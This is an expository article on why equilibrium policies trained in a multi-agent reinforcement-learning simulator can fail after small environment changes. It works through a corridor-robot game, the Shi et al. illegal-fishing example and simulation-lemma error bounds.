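# Why equilibrium policies learned in a simulator can fail when the environment changes slightly

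## Markov games, equilibria and the gap between simulator and deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Self-driving cars at a junction and warehouse robots are examples. Trial and error with real cars is slow, expensive and dangerous, so engineers usually train the agents in a simulator and then install the finished policies (rules for choosing actions) in the real system.

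No simulator is exact, so a single agent may simply perform worse in deployment than it did in training. When several agents are trained together, their designers usually want an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Policies that form an equilibrium in the simulator may not form one in a slightly different environment. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* that equilibria can be very sensitive to small changes. In their example, a game about illegal fishing, two nearly identical cities end with opposite outcomes.

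### A Markov game in one small table

The standard model for such problems is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which dates to Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition kernel, a reward function for each agent, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps. The transition kernel $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ is a table of probabilities with one row for each state $s$ and joint action $a$ (one action per agent) at step $h$. Each row gives the probability of every possible next state $s'$. At each step, all agents see the state, act simultaneously and collect their rewards, and then the game moves to the next state.

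In a simple example, two delivery robots, A and B, are at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, which is either clear or jammed. The game lasts two steps. In the first step, the corridor is clear and each robot chooses to wait or go. A robot that goes immediately receives a reward of 6, and one that waits receives 0. If at most one robot goes, the corridor stays clear. If both go, it jams with probability 0.7, so the transition kernel's row for "clear, both go" is 0.3 clear, 0.7 jammed. In the second step, the robots make no choices, and each receives 10 if the corridor is clear and 0 if it is jammed.

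An agent's value is its expected total reward from a given starting state when everyone follows a given joint policy $\pi$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

When both robots go, each has a value of 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9. The other three cases work the same way (A's value stands first in each cell):

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
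| **A goes** | 16, 10 | 9, 9 |

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a Markov game as a collection of payoff tables that the agents play repeatedly. The transition kernel affects the numbers in the cells, so an error in the kernel can change how the agents ought to play.

Many problems have no natural last step, so the model uses a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 instead of a horizon and multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Some papers, including *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021), multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ to return it to the scale of a single step's reward. Equivalent error bounds from different papers can therefore appear to differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

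### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the policy that gives an agent the highest reward when the others' policies are fixed. A's best response is to wait if B goes (10 against 9) and to go if B waits (16 against 10). Finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, known as a Markov decision process. As *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) points out, once the others' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state and step, the remaining agent faces an environment whose rules no longer change as the others learn.

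A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, one per agent, that are best responses to one another. The corridor game has three equilibria. In the first, A goes and B waits, so A gets a value of 16 and B gets 10. In the second, they swap roles. In the third, each robot goes with probability 6/7. The expected value of going is 16 × 1/7 + 9 × 6/7 = 10, the same as waiting, so neither robot can improve by changing its policy, and each gets an expected value of 10.

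A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) lets the agents coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose a traffic light picks at random, with equal probability, between signalling A to go and B to wait and signalling the reverse. Each robot's expected payoff is (16 + 10)/2 = 13. If A decides before seeing the light to ignore it, B still goes half the time, so A's expected payoff is (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5 if it always goes and 10 if it always waits. Both are below 13, and by symmetry the same holds for B, so following the light is a CCE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' actions depend on each other, but every Nash equilibrium is a CCE. Nash equilibria of general games are PPAD-hard to compute, and nobody knows an efficient method, whereas Chen and colleagues note that standard mathematical programming often finds a CCE efficiently.

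Exact equilibria are rarely within reach, so most results concern an ε-equilibrium, from which no agent can gain more than ε by departing alone. Formally, with $V_i^{\star,\pi_{-i}}$ for the value of agent $i$'s best response to the others' policies, the gap

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{s,\,i}\big\{V_i^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)\big\}$$

must not exceed ε. In the corridor "both go" has a gap of 1 and "both wait" has a gap of 6. But "both wait" pays each robot more. A small ε means little temptation to leave. It does not mean high earnings, and the distinction matters a good deal when the environment changes.

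### Single-agent, zero-sum, common-payoff and general-sum problems

How much trouble a changed environment can cause depends on how the agents' interests relate.

With a single agent there is one best achievable value, and an agent retrained perfectly in the new environment does at least as well there as its old policy would. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, keep much of this simplicity. All their equilibria have the same value, so we can know what the players will earn without knowing which equilibrium they will reach. Subramanian and colleagues note that if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Nash equilibrium and CCE also coincide in these games, according to *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020).

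In common-payoff games, all agents receive the same reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) observes that the best joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium. A central controller could treat the team as one agent, but without a controller the team can settle on a worse joint policy. For example, if two robots collide unless both keep to the same side, keeping left and keeping right can both be equilibria, even if the team's reward is 10 for left and only 5 for right.

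In a general-sum game, the agents' rewards can be related in any way. The corridor is a general-sum game. A's reward ranges from 10 to 16 across its Nash equilibria, and the equilibrium that is best for A is not the best for B. Most of the problems that model mismatch can cause specifically for groups of agents occur in general-sum games.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The nominal environment is the simulator or estimated model in which the policies are trained, and the deployed environment is the one in which they are used. Model mismatch is any difference between the two in transitions or rewards.

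The usual measure for transitions is the total variation (TV) distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Suppose that when both robots go, the probability of a jam is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.7 in the real corridor. The two rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7), and their TV distance is ½(|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.7|) = 0.2. Identical rows have distance 0, and rows with no next state in common have distance 1. The measure is convenient because an expected future value can shift by at most the TV distance times the spread between the best and worst future values. Here that limit is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is exactly the shift for "both go", since it is worth 11 to each robot in the simulator and 9 in the real corridor.

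Estimation error produces a mismatch between simulator and deployment even when the designers have the structure of the problem right. Subramanian and colleagues study a learner that samples every state and joint action $n$ times and uses the observed frequencies as its model. After 100 trials of "both go", the estimated jam rate is typically off from the true 0.7 by about 0.05. The number of joint actions to sample in each state also grows quickly, from four for two robots with two actions each to 1,024 for ten such robots. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency.

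More samples from a simulator do not correct errors in its physics. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list several causes of such errors: simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, rarely model the drop in battery voltage that weakens a motor under load, and replace people with simple agents that follow preset patterns. They add that a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting these inaccuracies. This makes the errors worse than random noise, because training pushes policies towards situations where the simulator overestimates their performance.

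Most simulators carry out an action instantly, but real machinery lags, as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes. In one assembly task listed in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025), real-world success was 50% when the simulator's timing model included noise and interpolation, and 0% when it did not. With several agents, delay has a further effect. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) describes a simulator that takes in all the robots' actions and produces the next state at once. On the real floor, some robots finish their commanded move before others, so the same joint action from the same state can lead to different next states. One robot's lag therefore changes a row of the transition kernel that all the robots share.

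A simulator's rewards can also be wrong. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-signal control, separates mismatches in observations, action execution, transitions and rewards. Execution errors are easy to include in the transition kernel, but observation errors are not, because the basic Markov game assumes that every agent sees the true state. Unlike the other mismatches, a reward error changes how performance is measured, so comparing a controller's score in the simulator with its score on the street tells us little. The benchmark therefore compares the controller with one trained directly on the deployment objective.

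Finally, a simulator that is accurate at deployment can become inaccurate later. *Position* (2026) argues for continued learning after deployment and lists hardware degradation and changing goals among the reasons.

Environment mismatch is distinct from a change of opponents and from deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues list learning without overfitting to particular agents, and learning among malicious or broken ones, as separate goals. When robot A meets a new opponent, only the other policy changes, while the transition kernel and rewards stay the same. A change of opponent and a change in the environment can still look the same to A. If B goes half the time, A finds the corridor jammed on 35% of the occasions when it goes itself, and it would find the same if B always went and the corridor had become less prone to jams. But a change in the corridor alters B's payoffs as well as A's,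 and so gives B a reason to behave differently, which a swap of opponents does not. In an attack, someone chooses the change to do harm. Nobody chooses an ordinary mismatch, although robust equilibrium, in which each agent plans for its own worst case, treats it as if someone had.

### Fixed policies, recomputed equilibria and one-sided adaptation

Suppose engineers train the robots in a simulator with a jam probability of 0.5. "Both go" gives each robot a reward of 11 there, so going beats waiting whatever the other robot does, and training ends with both robots going. The robots then move to the real corridor, where the table above applies. The outcome there depends on which robots adjust their policies.

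If nobody does, the policies are fixed, so both robots go and each earns 9 instead of 11. Each could now gain 1 by waiting, so the old equilibrium has become a 1-equilibrium. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a given policy's return in simulation and in reality the performance gap, and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the environments themselves. In a game, the performance gap can be zero even when a player could gain by changing its policy. Suppose the error runs the other way, with 0.7 in the simulator and 0.5 in the corridor, and the robots arrive with the policies "A goes, B waits". They earn 16 and 10 in both places, because their policies never reach the row that changed, but B would now gain 1 by going.

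Engineers get a recomputed equilibrium by solving the game again, or retraining all the agents together, in the deployed environment. For a single agent, this gives a definite benchmark, like the retrained controller in *Sim2Signal*. In the corridor, it gives three Nash equilibria. Robot A's payoff under its fixed policy is 7 lower than in the equilibrium where A goes and B waits, and 1 lower than in either of the others. Bounds on what fixed policies lose therefore don't determine how much payoffs change when all the agents retrain.

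One-sided adaptation means that some agents adjust to the deployed environment while others keep their old policies. Suppose A learns the true jam rate and B keeps its old policy. A's best response is to wait, which raises A's payoff from 9 to 10 and B's from 9 to 16, so B gets most of the benefit even though only A improved its model. If both robots learn the true rate but adapt separately, each expecting the other to keep going, both wait and get 10. Either robot would then gain 6 by going while the other waits.

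## A worked example: illegal fishing in two nearly identical cities

In the corridor, the simulator's jam probability was off by 0.2. In the fishing game of Shi and colleagues, changing one probability by just 0.002 replaces the game's only equilibrium with the opposite one. The game is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can work out exactly who loses from the change and how much.

### The rules and the rewards

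A fisher and a police officer play for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the fisher chooses legal or illegal fishing and the officer simultaneously chooses whether to patrol. Illegal fishing leads to a punishment with probability $p$, and legal fishing never does. The state is the number of punishments so far, from 0 to 100, and at 100 the fisher loses the licence.

Patrols affect only the officer's reward, not the chance of punishment. Each round, the fisher gets −1 for fishing legally, −20 for fishing illegally and being punished, and 0 for fishing illegally without being punished. The officer gets 1 for staying in, whatever the fisher does. For going on patrol, the officer gets 0 if the fishing is legal, 1 if it is illegal and punished, and 3 if it is illegal and unpunished.

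Averaged over the chance of punishment, illegal fishing gives the fisher −20$p$, and a patrol during illegal fishing gives the officer $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 3 = 3 - 2p$. The expected rewards for one round are therefore (fisher first):

| | Officer stays in | Officer patrols |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal fishing** | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Illegal fishing** | −20$p$, 1 | −20$p$, 3 − 2$p$ |

This is a rather strange model of policing, because the officer earns most when an offender gets away and does better among poachers than among law-abiding fishers. This will affect how we interpret the officer's losses later.

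In city A, $p$ is 0.049, and in city B it is 0.051. Everything else is the same, including the transition rows for legal fishing. The transition rows for illegal fishing in the two cities have a TV distance of 0.002.

### Why the equilibrium flips at p = 0.05

The fisher compares −1 with −20$p$, which are equal at $p = 0.05$. Illegal fishing is better for the fisher below that value, and legal fishing is better above it. The officer's choice doesn't affect the comparison.

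The officer's best response depends on the fisher's choice. Staying in is worth 1 either way, while a patrol is worth about 2.9 against illegal fishing and 0 against legal fishing. So the only equilibrium in city A is illegal fishing with patrols, and the only equilibrium in city B is legal fishing without them. A shared signal can't add any others, because the fisher would gain by ignoring a signal that ever recommended the worse action. Each city's single Nash equilibrium is therefore also its single CCE.

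This covers a single round, but in a longer game the fisher might avoid illegal fishing to protect the licence. Shi and colleagues rule this out by working backwards from the last round. They set the rewards at 100 punishments equal to the averages in the table, so a fisher without a licence can still fish illegally and still gets −20$p$ for it. The equilibrium payoffs in the last round are therefore the same at every punishment count. In the round before, one more punishment doesn't change future payoffs, so including them adds the same constant to all four cells and the best choices stay the same. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

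(They state that values are equal across punishment counts for any policy, which is too strong, because a policy could fish legally at some counts and illegally at others. The argument only needs it for the equilibrium, where it holds.)

The punishment count therefore doesn't affect anyone's payoff, and $p$ matters only because it changes the expected reward of the current round. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the example mixes uncertainty about rewards with uncertainty about transitions, and that they did not tailor it to the class of games in their theorems.

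### Payoffs when policies move between the cities

Shi and colleagues derive the equilibria and the formulas above, but they do not calculate what each player earns when policies from one city are used in the other. The per-round figures below follow by arithmetic from the rewards in their paper.

In city A, the equilibrium gives the fisher −20 × 0.049 = −0.98 and the officer 3 − 2 × 0.049 = 2.902. In city B, it gives them −1 and 1. After a move, the payoffs depend on who adjusts (fisher first):

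| Who adapts | From city A to city B | From city B to city A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed policies) | −1.02, 2.898 | −1, 1 |
| Only the fisher | −1, 0 | −0.98, 1 |
| Only the officer | −1.02, 2.898 | −1, 1 |
| Both (recomputed equilibrium) | −1, 1 | −0.98, 2.902 |

When the players carry city A's policies into city B, the fisher loses only 0.04 a round and the officer 0.004. Each loss is the TV distance of 0.002 times the spread in that player's rewards, which is 20 for the fisher and 2 for the officer on patrol. General bounds for fixed policies lead us to expect this kind of proportionate loss. The fisher could now gain 0.02 by switching to legal fishing, so the old equilibrium is still a 0.02-equilibrium for each round. When the players carry city B's policies into city A, their rewards don't change, because $p$ has no effect when the fisher fishes legally.

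Recomputing the equilibrium in city B raises the fisher's payoff by 0.02 and cuts the officer's by 1.898, compared with keeping the old policies there. Unlike a single agent, the officer can retrain perfectly and still lose about two thirds of its payoff, because the fisher's behaviour has also changed. When the move is from B to A, recomputing the equilibrium instead raises the officer's payoff by 1.902 a round.

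The officer does worst when only the fisher adapts to city B. The fisher switches to legal fishing, the officer keeps patrolling with no illegal fishing to catch, and the officer's reward falls from 2.898 to 0. The fisher's switch causes the entire loss. The officer could recover part of it by adapting too and staying in, which would raise its reward to 1.

If only the officer adapts, its policy doesn't change, since patrolling is still the best response to illegal fishing in city B. Knowing $p$ exactly doesn't help the officer here. It needs to know how the fisher will behave, because patrolling is the better choice if the chance of illegal fishing is above $1/(3-2p)$, which is about 34.5% in both cities.

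### A small loss for the fisher, a large one for the officer

Without an officer, the fisher would face a single-agent problem and would still switch from illegal to legal fishing at $p = 0.05$. Using the wrong city's policy would lower the fisher's payoff by 0.02 a round. The best policy can therefore change abruptly in single-agent problems as well as in games.

The difference lies in how the payoffs behave around the flip. Writing $V_F$ and $V_O$ for the equilibrium payoffs of the fisher and the officer per round,

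$$V_F(p) = \max(-1,\,-20p), \qquad V_O(p) = \begin{cases} 3-2p & \text{if } p < 0.05\\ 1 & \text{if } p > 0.05.\end{cases}$$

The fisher's payoff has a kink at 0.05 but no jump, because the fisher switches options exactly where the two are worth the same. The officer's payoff drops from 2.9 to 1 at that point. Near that point, the fisher is almost indifferent between the options and has no reason to consider how much the choice affects the officer.

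Making the cities more similar does not help the officer. If their punishment probabilities are $0.05 - \delta$ and $0.05 + \delta$, the fisher loses $20\delta$ a round by choosing wrongly in either city, while the officer's equilibrium payoffs differ by $1.9 + 2\delta$. The officer's payoff difference is about 95 times the fisher's loss for cities A and B, where $\delta = 0.001$, and about 950 times when $\delta = 0.0001$. The ratio grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, so a bound on the fisher's loss from a model error gives no useful bound on the officer's loss when the fisher responds to that error.

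Near-indifference also causes trouble when the model is perfect. In both cities, illegal fishing with patrols and legal fishing without them are each within 0.02 a round of equilibrium. An algorithm that stops once no player can gain more than 0.02 a round could return either pair in either city, and the officer would get 1 or about 2.9 depending on which one it happened to find. (Planning for the worst plausible $p$, as in a robust equilibrium, makes the fisher choose legal fishing in both cities.)

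### Two thousand rounds to a revoked licence

In Shi and colleagues' example, the fisher ends up with a revoked licence under city A's equilibrium and a clean record under city B's. This contrast requires a long game, because at 0.049 punishments per round, a fisher who always fishes illegally would take about 2,041 rounds on average to accumulate 100 punishments. Shi and colleagues require only that the number of rounds be large enough. After 100 rounds, a fisher in city A would typically have about five punishments and still hold the licence.

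The two end states also differ because the players use different policies in the two cities. The difference in $p$ leads to different end states only if somebody recomputes the policies. If the players keep city A's policies in city B, the fisher loses the licence there too, after about 1,961 rounds, which is 80 rounds sooner than in city A.

Losing the licence carries no penalty in this game, because the fisher can go on as before. Even a small penalty could change the equilibrium. With 99 punishments and one round to go, a fisher in city A gains 0.02 by fishing illegally and has a 4.9% chance of losing the licence. A one-off penalty of 0.41 for losing it, compared with 20 for an ordinary punishment, would roughly cancel that gain.

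Although revocation takes a long time, a fisher could easily lose the licence before learning from experience which city it was in. After 2,000 rounds of illegal fishing, the observed punishment rate would typically be off by about 0.005, while each city's true rate is only 0.001 from the threshold. Getting the typical error down to 0.001 would take about 47,500 rounds. This matters little to the fisher, because the wrong choice lowers its payoff by only 0.02 a round, or 40 over 2,000 rounds. But over the same period, the officer's equilibrium payoffs in the two cities differ by about 3,800.

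### The claim of a catastrophic drop

Shi and colleagues use the game to illustrate their claim that playing an equilibrium learned in a simulator might cause a "catastrophic drop" in one agent's payoff, or in everyone's, when the deployed environment differs slightly. The game doesn't support this claim if both players keep the policies they learned, because the largest loss is then the fisher's 0.04 a round.

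The claim does fit cases where only one player adapts. An officer who brings city A's policy to city B and meets a fisher who has already adjusted gets 0 instead of the expected 2.902. This drop is severe, but it comes from the fisher's new behaviour rather than directly from the small change in $p$. The two players never both lose heavily, because the fisher's payoff never falls more than 0.04 below what it was in the city it came from. The officer's reward is highest when crime goes unpunished, so its "catastrophic" loss occurs because the fisher has stopped breaking the law, which a city government might well prefer.

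The game shows that a tiny change in the environment can reverse the equilibrium and greatly alter a player's payoff. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues for a similar claim, that the equilibria of two nearby games can differ substantially.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) goes further, describing a cascade in which a small disturbance changes one agent's behaviour, this changes the environment for its peers, and they adapt in turn, so that even the smallest inaccuracy grows. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) gives a similar account. The fishing game has only the first step of such a cascade. The fisher's switch changes the officer's situation and the officer responds, but the response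 doesn't affect the fisher's payoff, so it stops there. A feedback loop would require each player's best choice to depend on the other's, as it does for the two robots in the corridor.

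## What a small model error does to policies that stay fixed

When the fisher and the officer kept city A's policies in city B, their losses per round were proportional to the error in the punishment probability. The losses were limited because the number of punishments did not affect later rewards. In most Markov games, a transition that the model gets wrong takes the agents to a state they did not expect, which can change their rewards for the rest of the task. The damage therefore depends on the length of the task as well as the size of the error.

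### How far a value can move

Suppose the nominal and deployed environments have the same horizon $H$ and the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at every step. Suppose also that each row of the nominal kernel $\hat P$ is within TV distance $\delta$ of the matching row of the deployed kernel $P$. For any fixed joint policy, let $V_h(s)$ be an agent's expected total reward from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards in the deployed environment, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be the same quantity in the nominal one. Let $D_h$ be the largest absolute difference between the two over all states.

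The proof works backwards from the last step. No transition matters after that step, so the two values are equal and $D_H = 0$. At an earlier step, the immediate rewards cancel and only the expected future values differ. For any joint action, adding and subtracting the same term splits this difference into two parts:

$$\sum_{s'} P\,V_{h+1} - \sum_{s'} \hat P\,\hat V_{h+1} = \sum_{s'} (P-\hat P)\,V_{h+1} + \sum_{s'} \hat P\,(V_{h+1}-\hat V_{h+1}).$$

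The first sum on the right is the effect of the error at this step. With $H-h$ steps still to come, future values lie between 0 and $H-h$, so this sum is at most $\delta(H-h)$, the TV distance times the spread. The second sum is an average of differences that already exist at the next step, so it is at most $D_{h+1}$. Averaging over the joint actions that the policy might choose cannot increase either limit. Therefore $D_h \le \delta(H-h) + D_{h+1}$, and adding up the steps gives

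$$D_1 \le \delta\big[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1\big] = \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

We can derive the same bound by following the states forwards. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) includes a lemma that if the error is at most $\delta$ per step, the distributions over states differ by at most $t\delta$ after $t$ steps, and never by more than 1. The reward after $t$ transitions is therefore off by at most $t\delta$, and summing over $t = 0, \dots, H-1$ gives the bound.

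Reward errors accumulate more slowly than transition errors because a wrong reward affects only its own step, while a wrong transition can affect every step after it. If each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the value changes by at most another $\varepsilon H$. Researchers call these bounds simulation lemmas. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the first one to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and notes that, in discounted problems, the transition-error term grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

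### From values to incentives

Let $B = \delta H(H-1)/2$. Since this bound holds for every joint policy, it also holds when one agent departs from the equilibrium. Let $\pi$ be an equilibrium in the simulator, and suppose agent $i$ considers switching to $\pi_i'$ in the deployed environment. Then

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}} \;\le\; \hat V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}} + B \;\le\; \hat V_i^{\pi} + B \;\le\; V_i^{\pi} + 2B.$$

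The first and last steps use the value bound. The middle step holds because no agent can gain by deviating from the equilibrium in the simulator. An agent can gain at most $2B$ by deviating in the deployed game, so the nominal equilibrium is a $\delta H(H-1)$-equilibrium of that game. If training stopped at an $\varepsilon_0$-equilibrium, we add $\varepsilon_0$ to this bound. The same proof works for a CCE, since an agent that ignores the recommendations produces another joint policy, to which the value bound also applies.

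In the corridor, the limit of 2 on the value error allows a gap of up to 4, but the actual gap was only 1. The change left the value of waiting at 10, and going had been worth 1 more than waiting in the simulator, so part of the drop in the value of going only removed that lead.

The old choice stays optimal if its lead is large enough. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves this for a system that scores several candidates in a model and picks the highest. The pick is truly the best if the best candidate's lead exceeds twice the largest scoring error. If the real jam probability were 0.54 instead of 0.7, the value error would be 0.4, and a lead of 1 would be enough, since it exceeds 0.8. Going would still be worth 10.6, and "both go" would remain an exact equilibrium.

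The proof assumes that every row is accurate, including rows the equilibrium policies never reach. But engineers often have good data only for situations their agents have visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this case. This version uses the model's average error on the collected data and adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data.

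To check an equilibrium, we must evaluate every possible departure from it as well as the equilibrium policies themselves. Thousands of runs in which robot A goes and robot B waits would not show how often the corridor jams when both go, and we need that frequency to tell whether B would gain by switching.

### A 0.2% chance over 1,000 steps

Imagine a robot that earns 1 per step for as long as it keeps working, up to 1,000 steps. In the simulator it never breaks down, so it earns 1,000. In the deployed environment, it has a 0.002 chance of breaking down for good after each step. The TV distance between the two rows is only 0.002, but the expected return is now

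$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.998^t = \frac{1-0.998^{1000}}{0.002} \approx 432.$$

The robot loses 568 of its expected 1,000, while the simple bound limits the loss to $0.002 \times 1000 \times 999/2 = 999$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains why this limit is too high. At every step, the simple bound adds 0.002 to the probability that something has gone wrong, without accounting for the probability that it already had, so over a long task the total can exceed 1.

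Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, meaning the probability that they share. If the rows differ by at most $\delta$, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Adding up the part that no longer overlaps gives

$$|V - \hat V| \le H - \frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.002$ and $H = 1000$, this bound is 568, exactly what the robot loses. No bound that uses only $\delta$ and $H$ can be tighter. When $\delta H$ is small, the two formulas nearly agree, so the simple one is good enough.

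The breakdowns reduce the robot's earnings, but no action would avoid them, so the robot has no reason to change its policy and retraining would not help. A model error affects incentives when agents can change their actions to avoid a loss or make a gain. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes, each with a breakdown chance of 0.002 per step in the simulator. It has no reason to prefer either and happens to learn the first. In the deployed environment, the chance is 0.004 on the first route and 0 on the second. Each route's row is off by only 0.002, but the first route now yields about 245 and the second yields 1,000, so the robot could gain 755 by switching.

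At this error and horizon, the equilibrium bound $\delta H(H-1)$ is 1,998, which is useless because no agent can earn more than 1,000. The formula guarantees that no agent can gain more than 10 over 1,000 steps only if $\delta$ is at most about 0.00001, or one wrong transition in 100,000. Few simulators of physical systems are likely to be that accurate in every row.

Adding agents can increase $\delta$, even though the number of agents does not appear in the formula. If each of ten robots has a 0.002 chance of failing per step and any failure ends the task for all ten, the task survives each step with probability $0.998^{10} \approx 0.980$. The error in the joint row is about 0.02, ten times the error for one robot, and the expected return is about 50 instead of 1,000.

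Adding agents can also help. If the task could continue while at least one of the ten robots still worked, the expected return would be about 952, more than double what a single robot achieves. Each robot's error is the same in both cases, so a designer who checks the robots one at a time would not see the difference.

### The theorem for discounted games

Subramanian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for general-sum games with a discount factor. Their equilibrium concept is the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state. Suppose the simulator's rewards are off by at most $\varepsilon$ and its rows by at most $\delta$ in TV distance. Then an $\alpha_{\text{opt}}$-equilibrium of the simulator is an $\alpha$-equilibrium of the deployed game, where

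$$\alpha \le 2\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(\hat r)}{1-\gamma}\Big) + \alpha_{\text{opt}}$$

and $\mathrm{span}(\hat r)$ is the difference between an agent's highest and lowest reward in the simulator. Here $\alpha$ is on the scale of one step's reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.002$ and no other errors, $\alpha$ is at most 0.396. In unscaled totals, an agent that can earn at most 100 could gain at most 39.6 by departing.

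The proof reduces the game to a single-agent problem for each player, in which that player finds a best response. The rows of each problem are averages of the game's rows over the other agents' actions. Averaging cannot increase the TV distance, so each player's problem in the simulator is still within $\delta$ of the same problem in deployment. A single-agent bound then applies to each player.

Subramanian and colleagues give a sharper version that replaces $\delta\,\mathrm{span}(\hat r)$ with the change in expected next-state value from using the deployed kernel instead of the simulator's. If future values barely depend on the next state, a large error in the kernel does little harm. In the fishing game, equilibrium payoffs do not depend on the punishment count, so the transition term is zero and only the error in expected rewards remains.

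For $\gamma$ close to 1, the standard formula overestimates the damage as it did over 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr show that, with accurate rewards between 0 and 1, the exact worst-case change in a fixed policy's unscaled value is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The transition error therefore works like a lower discount factor, $\gamma(1-\delta)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\delta = 0.002$, the value falls from 1,000 to about 334 in the worst case. The older bound allows a change of 1,998, almost twice the highest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is 100, the worst-case loss is 16.5, and the older bound is 19.8.

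TV distance also exaggerates some errors. Suppose a simulator places a robot exactly one millimetre from where it really ends up. The predicted and actual positions are different states, so the TV distance is 1, the same as if the simulator had placed the robot in another building. Subramanian and colleagues therefore give a second bound based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For an exact simulator equilibrium, it is

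$$\alpha \le 2\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma L_r \delta}{1-\gamma L_P}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is now the Wasserstein error, $L_r$ limits how fast rewards change with distance between states, and $L_P$ limits how far apart two neighbouring states can be after one step, relative to their current distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_r = 1$ per metre, $L_P = 0.9$ and an error of one millimetre, $\alpha$ is at most about 0.018. The theorem requires $\gamma L_P < 1$ and also limits how sharply the policies themselves can change between neighbouring states. An equilibrium in which a robot yields on one side of a painted line and goes on the other may fail that condition.

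Similar results go back at least to Ward Whitt's *Representation and Approximation of Noncooperative Sequential Games* (1980). According to Subramanian and colleagues, Whitt also shows that an approximate equilibrium of the approximating game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and he relates the two tolerances explicitly. His model is more general because the approximating game can have different states and actions from the original, as when a simulator divides a warehouse floor into a grid. The newer theorem assumes that the states and actions match, and states the bound directly in terms of the reward and transition errors.

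### Single-agent and zero-sum values cannot jump

So far, the policies have stayed the same. For a single agent, a similar limit applies to the value after perfect retraining. Let $B$ now be any bound on how far the value of a fixed policy can move, and let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy in the deployed environment. Its value in the simulator is at most $B$ lower, and the best simulator value is at least as high as that, so

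$$V^\star = V^{\pi^\star} \le \hat V^{\pi^\star} + B \le \hat V^\star + B.$$

Swapping the two environments gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the best achievable value differs between them by at most $B$. Subramanian and colleagues prove the discounted version in their appendix. By the argument used above for departures from an equilibrium, an agent that keeps the simulator's best policy loses at most $2B$ compared with the best policy in the deployed environment.

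The best policy can still change abruptly, as the fisher's did between the two cities, but when $B$ is small the old policy is almost as good as the new one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee against the worst opponent:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}.$$

Each payoff moves by at most $B$, so for each policy of player 1, the lowest payoff over the opponent's policies also moves by at most $B$. The value of the game is the highest of these guaranteed payoffs, so it too moves by at most $B$, even though the equilibrium policies may change abruptly.

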